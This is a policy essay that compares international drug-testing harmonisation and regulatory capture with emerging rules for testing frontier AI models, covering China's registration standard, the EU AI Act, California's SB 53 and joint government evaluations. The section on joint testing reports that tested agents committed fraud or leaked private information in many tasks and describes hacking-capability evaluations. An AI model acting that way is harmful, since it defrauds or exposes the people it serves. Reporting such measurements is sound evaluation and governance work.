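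The document requires the provider to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk and to update it at least monthly. The provider then draws at least 1,000 of these questions and has people check the model's answers, and at least 90 per cent must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample that it should. The second limit keeps a provider from passing by having its model refuse everything. For training data, people check at least 4,000 items, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable.

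Two laboratories that follow these instructions will run similar tests, even though each writes its own questions. A provider that skips them is unlikely to be registered, and it cannot lawfully offer the service to the public without registration. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had registered. China turned the document into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. The T marks a recommended standard, so the text remains formally voluntary, like the ICH stability guideline in the United States.

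The Chinese standard differs from a drug guideline in what it tests and in the evidence behind it. Its first group of risks is content that offends "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the state, and the others include discrimination and violations of trade secrets and personal privacy. It barely covers whether a model could help someone build a weapon or hack a power station. It also gives no evidence that a service with 90 per cent acceptable answers does less harm than one with 85 per cent. China has shown that a government can, within about two years, make an exact AI test a condition of reaching the market. It could do this because it already had a registration system and was willing to use it, and because judging whether an answer is acceptable is much easier than judging whether a model is dangerous.

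### Where each instrument stands

The bindingness scale rates a norm as voluntary (1), needed in practice to reach a market (2), named in a reference clause (3) or written out in the law itself (4).

| Instrument | Degree | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 1 | No penalty and no reporting duty |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 1 | No penalty, though companies published frameworks |
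| Companies' own safety frameworks | 1, but 3 in California | SB 53 makes large developers comply with what they publish |
| Evaluation duty in Article 55 of the AI Act | 4 | Binding since August 2025 and enforceable since August 2026, but the law does not describe the tests |
| EU Code of Practice | Between 2 and 3 | The Act names it as one way to show compliance, and other ways need the Commission's acceptance |
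| Harmonised standard for evaluating frontier models | None yet | It would have degree 3, with a presumption of conformity |
| Standards and best practices under SB 53 | 3, weakly | Developers must describe how they use them and need not follow any particular one |
| Review under Executive Order 14409 | 1 on paper, perhaps 2 | Voluntary by its terms, and critics see a licence in practice |
| White House Accord, 2026 | 1 | "Morally binding" only |
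| China's TC260-003, now GB/T 45654-2025 | 2 | A recommended standard that providers need in order to register |

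## How countries come to accept each other's tests

The EU, China and three American states now each set their own requirements for frontier developers, and a company that sells a model in all of them may have to test it several times for much the same purpose. Drug companies had the same problem before ICH. Common guidelines solved only part of it, because a regulator can accept a test method and still distrust the laboratory that used it.

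A country can accept three separate things from another:

- *The data.* The regulator treats a foreign study as if a domestic laboratory had done it, and draws its own conclusions.
- *The inspection.* The regulator relies on a foreign inspector's finding that a laboratory or factory is sound, and does not send its own people.
- *The decision.* A foreign approval counts as approval at home.

Drug regulators accept a great deal of foreign data and, more recently, foreign inspections. Outside the EU, they have kept the decision to themselves.

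### Industrial Bio-Test and good laboratory practice

In the 1970s Industrial Bio-Test, a contract laboratory near Chicago, ran by common estimates more than a third of American toxicology tests, for makers of drugs, pesticides and household chemicals. In 1976 Adrian Gross, a pathologist at the FDA, became suspicious of its rat study of the painkiller naproxen, and the agency inspected the original records. Rats had died and decomposed in their cages. Staff had replaced dead animals with new ones without recording it, and some reports contained results of tests the laboratory had never run. A federal jury convicted three former officials of the company in 1983. By then American and Canadian regulators were re-examining many pesticides they had approved partly on the laboratory's data.

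The tests looked acceptable in the written reports, which were normally all that reviewers saw. The FDA therefore issued regulations in December 1978 on how laboratories work, known as good laboratory practice (GLP). They require a named scientist to take responsibility for each study, a written plan before the study starts, and a quality unit independent of the study to check the work. The laboratory must also identify the substance it tested and archive the raw data and tissue samples. GLP lets inspectors check that staff did what the report describes, but it does not ensure that a study is well designed or relevant to people.

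### The 1981 decision on Mutual Acceptance of Data

In 1981 the Council of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly rich countries, adopted a decision on Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD). The OECD explains that members must accept safety data from other participating countries if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and its GLP principles. This was cheaper than having other countries respond with their own laboratory rules and send their own inspectors abroad.

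Accepting a foreign study means only that a regulator cannot make a company repeat it just because it was done abroad. The regulator may still take tumours found in the study more seriously than a foreign regulator did, ask for a different study, or refuse the product.

The duty to accept data was binding from the start, but the arrangements that made it reasonable came later. In 1983 the Council only recommended that members recognise each other's checks on GLP (OECD, 1995). In 1989 it required every member to set up a monitoring procedure with inspections and study audits, and it limited the duty of acceptance to data from countries that had done so, according to the Government of Canada. The checks became mandatory because the duty to accept data depended on them. The British MHRA Inspectorate's blog post *Being signed up to the OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data agreement* (2019) stresses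 that the Council's decisions legally bind all members.

The system now has four parts:

1. *Test guidelines.* They fix matters such as the species, the number of animals, the doses and the duration. For medicines, companies mostly follow ICH's safety guidelines instead, so drug regulators rely mainly on the other three parts.
2. *GLP.* Laboratories in every participating country keep the same kinds of records.
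3. *National monitoring.* An authority in each country inspects its laboratories periodically, and a laboratory that it finds in order counts as GLP-compliant, as the OECD describes.
4. *Visits between monitors.* Experts from other countries assess each national monitoring programme on site. OECD's *Chemical Safety and Biosafety Progress Report* (2021) gives the interval as ten years.

Countries do not have to accept data from a country whose monitoring programme has not passed such an evaluation, according to OECD's *National GLP Compliance Monitoring Programmes*. A regulator in Ottawa therefore does not have to assess a laboratory in Bangalore if it trusts the Indian inspectorate, which foreign inspectors have watched at work.

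Countries outside the OECD have been able to join the system since 1997, on terms that favour existing members. A newcomer starts as a provisional adherent and must accept the others' data at once, though nobody yet has to accept its own. According to the OECD, it becomes a full adherent after three experts visit and the evaluation succeeds. Seven countries had done this by 2021: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand. The OECD noted that Argentina's status covered industrial chemicals, pesticides and biocides but not medicines. Sooksomboon (2025) still counts seven in *Development of Compliance Monitoring Authority to OECD GLP Mutual Acceptance of Data*. Laboratories in these countries can sell safety studies to companies anywhere in the system, which gives their governments a strong reason to pay for an inspectorate.

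### What the system saves

OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* puts the net savings from the organisation's chemical safety programme, of which MAD is the main part, at about €309.5 million a year. Most of the calculation comes down to one formula:

savings = r × (k − 1) × N × C

Here N is the number of new products a year, C the cost of testing one of them, and k the number of world regions in which a company sells it. The share r is the part of the tests that a company would have to repeat in each further region if the system did not exist. For pesticides the OECD uses 11 new products, €21.5 million each, 3.5 regions and a share of 35 per cent:

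0.35 × 2.5 × 11 × €21.5 million = €206.9 million

Similar calculations give €61.3 million for biocides, such as disinfectants, and €44.7 million for new industrial chemicals. Smaller items bring the total to €317.9 million, and the OECD then subtracts €8.4 million for its own staff and national delegates' time and travel. It also estimates that the programme spares 32,702 animals a year from tests of new industrial chemicals alone, partly through computer methods that predict toxicity without a test.

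The weak point in the estimate is r, the share of tests that regulators would reject without the system. Nobody can observe that share, so the OECD asked the companies, which benefit from the system. The OECD considers its shares conservative, because countries would be unlikely to accept 65 to 70 per cent of data produced by someone else's methods. If the true share for pesticides were half as large, the saving would be too. The conclusion that the programme pays for itself is much safer than the exact figure, because the saving on pesticides alone would cover the €8.4 million cost even if companies would otherwise have to repeat only 1.5 per cent of their pesticide tests. That cost is too low, though, since it leaves out what governments spend on inspectors and what laboratories spend on GLP. The estimate also leaves out medicines.

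### The EU–US agreement on inspections

MAD spread the work of inspecting laboratories among many countries. The EU and the United States took 21 years to do the same for drug factories. In May 1998 they signed a mutual recognition agreement covering several industries, with an annex on drug factory inspections that gave them three years to establish that their inspectorates were equivalent. The FDA had to judge each member state's inspectorate separately, the three years ran out, and both sides went on inspecting the same factories.

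Two changes got the agreement moving. In 2012 Congress allowed the FDA to rely on foreign inspectorates that it found capable of inspecting to American standards, an easier condition to meet than equivalence. From 2014, FDA staff went along on EU inspectorates' audits of one another and saw how the inspectors worked. The two sides agreed a new annex in 2017. The FDA recognised eight member states that November and the last, Slovakia, in July 2019.

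Since then each side has normally relied on the other's inspections of factories in its own territory. European importers no longer have to retest each batch of medicine made in the United States, and the FDA can send more of its inspectors to countries such as India and China. Either side may still do its own inspection when it sees a reason to. The agreement at first left out vaccines and medicines made from human plasma, and it does not cover the hospitals that run clinical trials. For those hospitals, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency share inspection plans and findings, but neither has to accept the other's conclusions.

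These were two of the best-funded drug regulators in the world, and they applied similar rules. Reading each other's rules had not created enough trust, so they watched each other's inspectors for several years before using the agreement.

### Guideline E5 and bridging studies

Inspection cannot establish whether a foreign clinical trial's results apply to American patients. A trial can meet the FDA's conditions on good clinical practice and checkable data and still provide little evidence about how a drug will affect Americans.

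ICH's guideline E5, adopted in 1998, deals with this. It sorts the possible reasons for a difference into two groups. Intrinsic factors belong to the patient, such as genes, body weight and the speed at which the liver breaks down a drug. Extrinsic factors belong to the surroundings, such as diet, medical practice and the treatments that patients already receive. The regulator then works through three questions:

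1. Does the foreign evidence meet local standards for showing that a drug is safe and works?
2. Is this drug likely to be sensitive to such factors? A drug that the body hardly breaks down, and that is safe over a wide range of doses, is less likely to be.
3. If doubt remains, what is the smallest study that would settle it?

That smallest study is called a bridging study. It may only measure the drug's concentration in local volunteers' blood, or it may be a controlled trial that compares several doses in local patients. If the response matches the foreign one, the regulator can rely on the foreign trials for everything else. If patients respond in the same way at a different dose, the regulator can change the dose.

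Some of the differences between populations are real. In 2005 the FDA recommended a lower starting dose of the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin for patients of Asian descent, after a study found about twice as much of the drug in their blood. Japan approved sildenafil (Viagra) in January 1999, largely on the basis of foreign trials supported by smaller Japanese ones. It allowed doses of up to 50 milligrams, while the United States allowed up to 100.

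But E5 lets the receiving regulator decide how much doubt is reasonable, so a country can use it to make foreign companies run trials at its own hospitals. The United States has also insisted on local evidence. In February 2022 the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 that the makers of sintilimab, a lung cancer drug tested only in China, should run another trial relevant to American patients before approval. Besides raising concerns about ethnicity, the FDA objected that the trial had not compared sintilimab with a better treatment that had since become standard in the United States.

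### Why regulators keep the decision

Only the EU shares the approval decision itself. Its member states recognise one another's national approvals unless they see a potential serious risk to public health, and an EU procedure settles disputes. Since January 2024 the British regulator has run a fast procedure for medicines that certain foreign regulators have already approved, but it still issues its own approval and can refuse.

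Thalidomide is a strong argument for each country making its own approval decisions. West Germany and Britain allowed its sale in the late 1950s. If the United States had automatically accepted foreign approvals, Frances Kelsey's doubts about the evidence would not have kept it out of American pharmacies. Separate decisions give regulators several chances to reject a bad drug, and they cost fairly little once regulators share the data, which is the expensive part.

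### Three joint tests of AI models

Countries have not yet agreed to accept even each other's AI test data, but the International Network has tried to find out how closely its members' data agree. In autumn 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks. The network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), published their scores side by side. The benchmarks included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test. Some SQuAD 2.0 questions cannot be answered from the text, which tests whether the model makes up an answer.

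| Score, per cent | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, first result | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| GSM8K, after correction | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The institutes exchanged code and logs and traced the gap on GSM8K to differences in how they had extracted final answers from the model's text and in the limits they had set on the length of its reasoning. The gap on SQuAD came from different choices of method, not a mistake. The American team had let the model reason step by step and had spent more time improving its instructions, while the other two had used basic ones. If the threshold had been 80 per cent, one government would have placed the model above it and two below it, although all three had tested it honestly.

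*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) covers the second exercise. Members tested two models with downloadable weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on prompts in ten languages. Human reviewers found that the AI models used to grade the answers made errors in several languages, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. For the hacking tasks, members agreed on the prompts beforehand, which avoided the reconciliation work of the first round.

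The third exercise, described in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), tested agents. The United States was not among the nine members that took part. One half of the exercise tested whether two agents would commit fraud or leak private information in 156 tasks per language. The larger model behaved safely in about 46 per cent of tasks on average, and the smaller one in about 23 per cent. The two AI graders disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the grader and the language. Human reviewers also sometimes disagreed with each other, for instance on whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Countries with different privacy laws could reasonably answer that question differently.

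In the other half, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran 119 hacking tasks on two open models, ten times each, while varying settings such as the prompt, the tools and the computing budget. Most settings had little effect on the success rate, and the choice of benchmark mattered far more. The logs showed signs of faults in the test environment in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. One task told the model to open a file called encrypt.txt when the file was actually called encrypt.py, and that mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. The published report also contradicts itself about which model got worse when the testers raised the temperature, the setting that makes answers more random. GLP requires a quality unit to catch such errors before a report leaves the laboratory.

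The exercises suggest that countries can accept some test results more readily than others. If a foreign institute shows that a model can break into a given system, and its logs confirm this, a second country has little reason to repeat the test. If the institute reports that the model failed, the second country needs to know how hard the institute tried to get it to succeed. Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science partly reflects this difference. Evaluators should always grade in the same way, but may adapt their prompts to each model when they want to know what it can do at its best. Two institutes that follow this advice can still get different scores, and the higher one is then usually the better evidence of ability. Governments could therefore agree fairly soon to accept each other's findings of danger, but they would need inspections,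 or at least a positive control, to accept each other's findings of safety.

### A bridging study for languages

The language tests address nearly the same question as E5, whether a result obtained elsewhere holds at home. In the third exercise, the larger model behaved safely in 57.1 per cent of tasks in English and 47.4 per cent in Farsi. A government whose citizens speak Farsi could accept the English report and ask for a small extra test in its own language, as Japan did with doses of sildenafil.

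The results of such a test need careful interpretation. On tasks involving private information, the smaller model was 8 percentage points safer in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that analysed the results found that the model had failed more often to operate its tools in Farsi, and so could not complete the harmful instructions. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves. A bridging result for a drug stays valid because the drug does not change, but this result might not hold for the next model.

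### Proposals for mutual recognition in AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that governments create an International AI Organization to certify countries rather than companies, based on whether each country enforces agreed minimum standards on its AI developers. Countries in the scheme would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries, and might also refuse to export specialised chips to those countries. The model comes from civil aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering, where international bodies set standards and review how well states apply them.

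Certifying countries rather than companies resembles MAD, which evaluates the inspectorate rather than each laboratory. This has an advantage for AI, because only the national regulator would deal with the developers, and their secrets would not have to leave the country. But the penalty is much harsher. A country that fails an OECD evaluation loses the guarantee that others will accept its studies, whereas an uncertified country under this proposal would lose access to markets. Trager and colleagues argue that this makes the scheme robust, since a member could not avoid enforcing it without organising others. The scheme would be hard to start, however. If the United States stayed out, the remaining countries would have to ban a large part of their own software, and few governments would do that for a certificate. Trager and colleagues suggest beginning with a small group if necessary. The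 scheme also requires agreed minimum standards, which governments still lack three years after the proposal.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) proposes more modest ways to make rules compatible. It distinguishes technical interoperability, which lets systems exchange data, from regulatory interoperability, a deliberate overlap between different countries' rules. Drawing on case studies of nanomaterials, European geographic data, telecommunications and the internet, it recommends early agreement on definitions and measurements and some way of verifying compliance. Its plan for governments starts with basic standards, adds verification systems from the third year, and reaches cross-border integration in the fourth and fifth. This order matches the history of MAD, but the timetable looks optimistic, given that the OECD took eight years to go from its decision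 to compulsory monitoring, and the EU and the United States took 21.

Two proposals from the end of 2026 are less detailed. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) from the Prime Minister's Office. The announcement does not propose mutual acceptance, though a clause on it would fit most naturally under independent checks. Talks at the G20 would include China and India, which are not in the International Network, but would probably produce a vaguer text.

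Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, comes closest to the drug model. It calls on governments to align their test specifications, standards of evidence and qualifications for evaluators, to run joint exercises, and then to recognise one another's assessments "where requirements and methods are equivalent". It also calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft would save money under mutual recognition, as the pesticide companies do, but that does not make the proposal wrong. The requirement of equivalence is more worrying, because the EU and the United States were stuck on that condition for years until they replaced it.

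### One report for Brussels and Sacramento

Suppose an independent laboratory spends four weeks testing a new model's hacking ability. It finds that the model solves 12 of 50 tasks and concludes that the model is below the developer's threshold. The developer wants to use the report in the EU and in California.

| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that calls for the test | Article 55 of the AI Act, with the Code of Practice as one way to comply | None. The developer's own framework determines the tests |
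| Who judges the report | The AI Office, which can also test the model itself | Nobody approves it. The attorney general can act on false statements or a broken framework |
| Quality of the test | Valid, reproducible, and at least as thorough as a likely misuser's efforts | Whatever the framework promises |
| The evaluator | Qualified, with enough access, time and computing power | The developer discloses how far it used outside evaluators |
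| Legal basis for recognising a foreign report | None specific to these models | None |

California would in effect accept the report today, because SB 53 requires the developer only to publish a summary of its assessments. The developer could cite a report written for the AI Office, provided the test was the one promised in its framework. A report written only for California might well not satisfy the AI Office, which would want to know how hard the laboratory tried before it recorded 38 failures and would need similar evidence on the other three risks in the Code.

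Formal recognition would require new law on both sides. The AI Act provides for agreements that let foreign bodies certify high-risk systems but not general-purpose models. The AI Office could still weigh a foreign report like any other evidence, and it could publish the conditions under which it would normally do so. California would first have to require tests and then employ people able to judge them. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that the state, like dozens of countries, wants compulsory audits, but that its lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do. As a state, California cannot make a treaty, but it could sign a non-binding memorandum with the Commission or leave the matter to the federal government, which negotiated the agreement on drug inspections. The one similar provision in SB 53 lets the state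 designate federal incident-reporting rules as an acceptable substitute for its own, but it does not cover tests or foreign rules.

Some requirements would be the same in both places. The report would have to identify the exact model, since a developer can change a model or its safeguards after the test. A digital fingerprint of the weights would do what a batch number does for a drug. The laboratory would have to keep complete logs, so that someone could check its 38 failures for misnamed files. Both governments would also need to know that the laboratory was independent. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposes that developers should not own or govern the evaluators they rely on or have other significant business with them, and that no payment should depend on the findings.

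Nobody checks whether a given laboratory meets such conditions. The government institutes AISI and CAISI could do this, but they run evaluations themselves, whereas a GLP inspectorate normally inspects other people's studies. They would need a separate inspection unit, and foreign colleagues would then need to visit it.

### Secret tests, closed models and China

Other countries would find it nearly impossible to recognise the American review of AI models' hacking ability. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House settled its voluntary framework in early August. The benchmark behind it is classified, so a foreign government might learn whether the NSA had classed a model as a "covered frontier model" without seeing the test or the score. It would have to accept the American decision without the data, whereas drug regulators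 share data and make their own decisions. Close intelligence partners such as Britain, Canada and Australia might see more under existing arrangements, but the EU as an institution is not part of them.

Limited access to models also makes it hard for countries to check each other's tests. The Network used models that anyone can download for its first two exercises and the hacking half of the third, partly because this required no developer's permission. The strongest models are closed. AISI and CAISI test some of them before release under voluntary agreements, and the AI Office can demand access for its own purposes, but the institutes in Kenya or Singapore have no comparable power. These institutes would gain the most from mutual acceptance, as small drug regulators do, but they are the least able to check what they accept. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues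 that access to a company is not enough either.

China is neither a member of the Network nor a full adherent to MAD. Its drug regulator nevertheless joined ICH, and applications in many countries now include Chinese trials, so governments that distrust each other can still exchange data. This is harder for AI because China's registration test mostly measures whether a model's answers are politically and socially acceptable, which no Western regulator needs to know, and because hacking ability is a military matter for both sides. To accept each other's hacking tests, each government would have to show the other how well it can measure a weapon. Each side can already check some of the other's results without an agreement, as AISI and CAISI did when they tested the Chinese model Kimi K3, but only for models whose weights are public.

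## How industry influences the rules, and what limits it

Companies run most of the tests on medicines and on AI models, so governments need their knowledge to write sensible testing rules. Companies also gain or lose a lot of money depending on the rules. Since the 1990s, critics have accused ICH of giving the drug industry too much influence, and campaigners now make the same complaint about AI companies.

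### A test for capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as the repeated steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges it should show three things:

1. *What the public interest required*, in terms specific enough that somebody could prove them wrong.
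2. *How the rule departed from it*, in the direction the industry wanted.
3. *What the industry did to cause this*, with evidence that its action plausibly accounts for an appreciable part of the change.

Accusers often show that an industry had a motive to influence the rules, but not what it did, which is hard to document. Carpenter and Moss compare this to convicting a son of murder because he quarrelled with his father a few days before the father died. They accept that their standard will miss some real cases. This is a serious drawback here, because ICH's working groups meet in private and AI companies deal with governments partly in confidence, so outsiders may find no proof even where an industry did steer the rules.

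The public interest is also hard to define. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that it could be defined by the statutes a legislature has passed. That works fairly well for medicines, since the law requires evidence that they are safe and effective, but less well for frontier AI, which few statutes cover.

Regulatory capture is weak if industry has made a regulation worse but the public is still better off with it than without it, and strong if the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new one. Some companies want strict rules that keep newcomers out of the market, which was the main worry of economists in the 1970s. Others want lax rules or lax enforcement, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. ICH's critics have alleged both. Participants in the WHO's 2001 meeting feared that strict manufacturing standards would drive out small producers, while other critics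 accuse ICH of lowering the standards for safety tests.

### Industry's seat at ICH

During ICH's first 25 years, regulators and trade associations decided together what evidence a new drug needed, according to *Transnational pharmacogovernance* (Wiktorowicz, Moscou and Lexchin, 2018). Three industry associations held half the votes on the Steering Committee and could propose topics for new guidelines. IFPMA, the manufacturers' federation, paid for the secretariat at first and housed it in its Geneva head office.

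Dagron found that EU law required the European regulator's experts to have no financial interest in the industry that could affect their impartiality, but industry's own experts faced no such rule. In its founding documents, ICH asked only that experts reflect the views of the organisation that sent them. The public could not read the working groups' internal papers, so outsiders could not see whose argument had prevailed.

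In its 1996 Uppsala Declaration, Health Action International, a network that campaigns on access to medicines, criticised industry's role. The independent French drug bulletin *Prescrire* called ICH "an exclusive club" in 2010. The legal scholar Ayelet Berman used ICH as a case in a 2017 essay on capture in international standard-setting.

The sociologists Abraham and Reed make the most detailed charge. In *Progress, innovation and regulatory science in drug development*, they argue that regulators and companies used the promise of innovative drugs to justify looser toxicology standards. They examined four sets of guidelines, on side-effect reports, the number of patients in trials, cancer tests and the length of animal studies. Lexchin (2011), in *Who's Calling the Tune*, quotes their conclusion that ICH "consistently failed to take opportunities to harmonise regulatory standards upwards".

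Lexchin also checks the promise of innovation against *Prescrire*'s ratings. Of nearly 1,000 new drugs or new uses of older drugs that reached the French market from 2000 to 2009, *Prescrire* rated two as major advances where no treatment had existed and 18 as important advances with limitations. These ratings weaken the claim that faster approval brings many better medicines, though they do not show what would have happened without ICH. Much of this criticism comes from a small circle of scholars. Lexchin also co-wrote the 2018 study, and Abraham led a later one on cancer tests.

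Dagron cites guideline E1, on how many people should take a long-term medicine before approval, as an example of a political choice inside a technical text. E1 recommends treating 300 to 600 patients for six months, although some side effects appear only later. Dagron leaves out that E1 also recommends treating at least 100 patients for a year. If a late side effect occurs in 3 patients in 100, the chance that none of those 100 has it is 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5 per cent. For one that occurs in 1 in 100, the chance is 37 per cent. E1 therefore leaves rarer late effects to be found after approval. A larger trial would find more of them before approval but would keep the drug from patients for longer.

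### Nine months for the dog study

Guideline S4 covers animal studies of harm from long-term treatment. Companies do these studies in rodents and in a second species, usually dogs or monkeys. By 1991 the EU, Japan and the United States had agreed on six months for rodents. For the second species, the EU accepted six months and the FDA expected twelve, so companies often ran partly duplicate studies of both lengths.

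The regulators reviewed their own experience and chose 16 cases in which to compare six-month and twelve-month results more closely. ICH's *Duration of Chronic Toxicity Testing in Animals* (1998) describes three outcomes but doesn't give the number of cases for each. In some cases, the longer study found nothing new. In others, the regulators disagreed about whether the two studies were similar enough to compare. In a number of cases, effects had appeared by twelve months but not by six. The regulators concluded that a nine-month study would have, or could have, detected these effects, but they could not agree on whether the effects mattered for patients. ICH set the study length at nine months.

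To serve the public interest, the study should last long enough to reveal harm that matters to people who take a drug for years, but no longer, because extra months use more resources and can delay treatment.

The American study went from twelve months to nine, and the EU still accepted six, so neither side's minimum rose. Europeans may have lost out too, because they had benefited from the FDA's twelve-month study when they took drugs sold on both sides of the Atlantic.

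The evidence that nine months was enough is thin. If pathologists find liver damage in dogs after twelve months, and an earlier study found none after six, neither study shows whether the damage would have been visible at nine. Nine is also halfway between six and twelve, so it looks more like a compromise than a biological finding.

The FDA answered part of this worry in its *International Conference on Harmonisation; Guidance on the Duration of Chronic Toxicity Testing* (1999). It accepted nine-month studies for most drugs but noted that twelve months might be more appropriate for the first drug of a new type and for long-term drugs approved on short trials that measure an indirect sign of benefit, such as some AIDS treatments. This kept the longer study available where evidence from people would be scarcest. The FDA also noted that six months might be enough for drugs that patients take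 only occasionally, such as those for migraine.

Industry had a clear motive, since shorter studies cost less, and it had a seat in the working group. But the regulators compared the 16 cases themselves, and agencies that wanted six months and agencies that wanted twelve could have compromised on nine without any pressure from companies. The published record does not show that industry caused the change, so capture is unproven by Carpenter and Moss's standard.

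The consultation provided little outside scrutiny, as the FDA invited comments from 18 November 1997 to 20 January 1998 and received none. For conventional chemical drugs, FDA's *CDER Streamlined Nonclinical Studies and Acceptable New Approach Methodologies (NAMs)* still lists the standard six months for rodents and nine for other species, but only three months for some severe diseases, such as advanced cancer.

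### Who chose the test compounds

Industry's role is much better documented in a decision about cancer tests. In the 1990s, industry and the European regulators wanted to drop the long mouse study and rely on rats alone. The FDA refused because substances that cause cancer in more than one species are the greatest threat to people. A 1997 compromise let companies replace the long mouse study with a six-month test in genetically engineered mice, which should develop tumours sooner. Abraham and Ballinger (2012), who interviewed 53 people in Europe and the United States, report in *Science, politics, and health in the brave new world* that ICH's own experts acknowledged that nobody had validated the new tests for this purpose.

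Industry then ran the validation programme, which cost $35 million and involved 55 laboratories. Thirty companies provided the core funding, and all nine members of the steering committee came from industry. The programme did not consult the International Agency for Research on Cancer, the WHO's cancer body. A leading industry proponent justified this by disagreeing with how the agency had classified certain chemicals.

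The programme tested 21 compounds, of which six cause cancer in people and 15 do not. It could therefore measure false alarms, which cost companies money, more precisely than missed carcinogens, which endanger patients. Even if the new test had flagged all six carcinogens, its true detection rate could have been as low as 61 per cent, because a test with that rate has a 5 per cent chance of detecting six in a row. Such a test would miss almost four carcinogens in ten. By the same calculation, a perfect result on the 15 harmless compounds would be consistent with a false alarm rate of at most 18 per cent. A former senior FDA scientist told Abraham and Ballinger that regulators would have chosen different compounds, but that the agency went along with the selection.

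Officials and companies describe the episode as joint learning about a new method. They have a point that false alarms can also hurt patients by stopping a useful drug. A balanced list would also have been hard to assemble, because scientists know of few medicines that cause cancer in people. But critics had warned early on that the tests were unproven, and a regulator that was simply learning would probably have wanted the evidence before changing the standard.

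This case comes much closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture than S4 does. The departure is clear, and companies controlled the evidence that was supposed to justify it. The amount of harm is uncertain, because cancers that take decades to appear are very hard to trace to a drug. Capture was also incomplete, since the FDA had kept a second species in the requirements and regulators later took more control over how companies used the tests.

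### What companies contribute

Defenders of ICH first point to the harm of having no common rules. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, note that if countries ask for different data, companies may have to run additional animal studies and trials, which expose more patients to experimental drugs. At a workshop recorded in the Institute of Medicine's *International Regulatory Harmonization Amid Globalization of Drug Development* (2013), a speaker named Ward called the involvement of both regulators and industry key to ICH's success. Companies know which tests laboratories can run, and they own much of the data, including the confidential assessments behind the recent study of rat cancer tests.

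Even Lexchin agrees that shared standards make sense if countries settle on the highest ones. Companies' expertise is a good reason for them to supply data, sit in working groups and comment on drafts, but not to hold half the votes. ICH has continued to produce guidelines since companies lost that share.

### Votes and outcomes since 2015

ICH has reduced industry's formal power. From 2012, only regulators could chair the committees that draft guidelines. The 2015 reform gave regulators the final decision and replaced industry's funding of the organisation with membership fees. Industry still helps draft the guidelines. IFPMA alone now has more than 40 experts and alternates in over 20 working and discussion groups, and the American, European and Japanese associations send their own experts.

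The shorter dog study can't be used to judge whether the reforms mattered, because the FDA published the change from twelve to nine months in 1999, not in 2013 as Wiktorowicz and colleagues state. The 2022 revision that lets companies make a case for skipping the rat cancer study is a better comparison. It also reduced testing, but this time regulators judged the companies' forecasts blind and rejected some of them. This was a much better check than the mouse programme, but ICH designed it in 2013, so the improvement came from the study's design and can't be credited to the 2015 votes.

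Regulators and companies still work closely together. Vahle and colleagues, who represented industry, want a close partnership in applying the revision. There is little evidence so far that the reform, which changed who votes, has also changed what ICH decides. The clearest sign of a change would be a guideline that regulators adopted over the objections of industry's experts, but outsiders would struggle to identify one because the drafting is confidential.

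### Company standards and the EU Code

AI companies are setting up a forum that gives them more control than drug companies ever had at ICH, where regulators held half the votes even in the early years. Mascellino reports that the six companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and that President Trump told reporters AI firms should police themselves.

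The Accord creates no regulation, so industry has none to capture yet. But standards that six leading companies agree on might well count as the "industry-consensus best practices" that developers have to describe under California's SB 53. A company could then meet part of its legal duty by describing standards it had helped write.

In the EU, independent experts held the pen for the Code of Practice, but model providers got separate workshops with them. Two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained about this in April 2025. One change to the text can be put through Carpenter and Moss's test:

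- *The public interest.* The AI Act defines systemic risk to include effects on fundamental rights.
- *The departure.* The first draft, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. The final Code dropped it from the four that every signatory must examine, although providers still have to consider whether their models pose other risks.
- *The industry's action.* Google and Meta publicly criticised the drafts as going too far. But the drafters may have judged that other EU laws deal with discrimination better.

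The evidence supports influence but does not prove capture. In other respects the Code remained demanding, particularly on outside evaluation.

### Who pays the testers and who grants access

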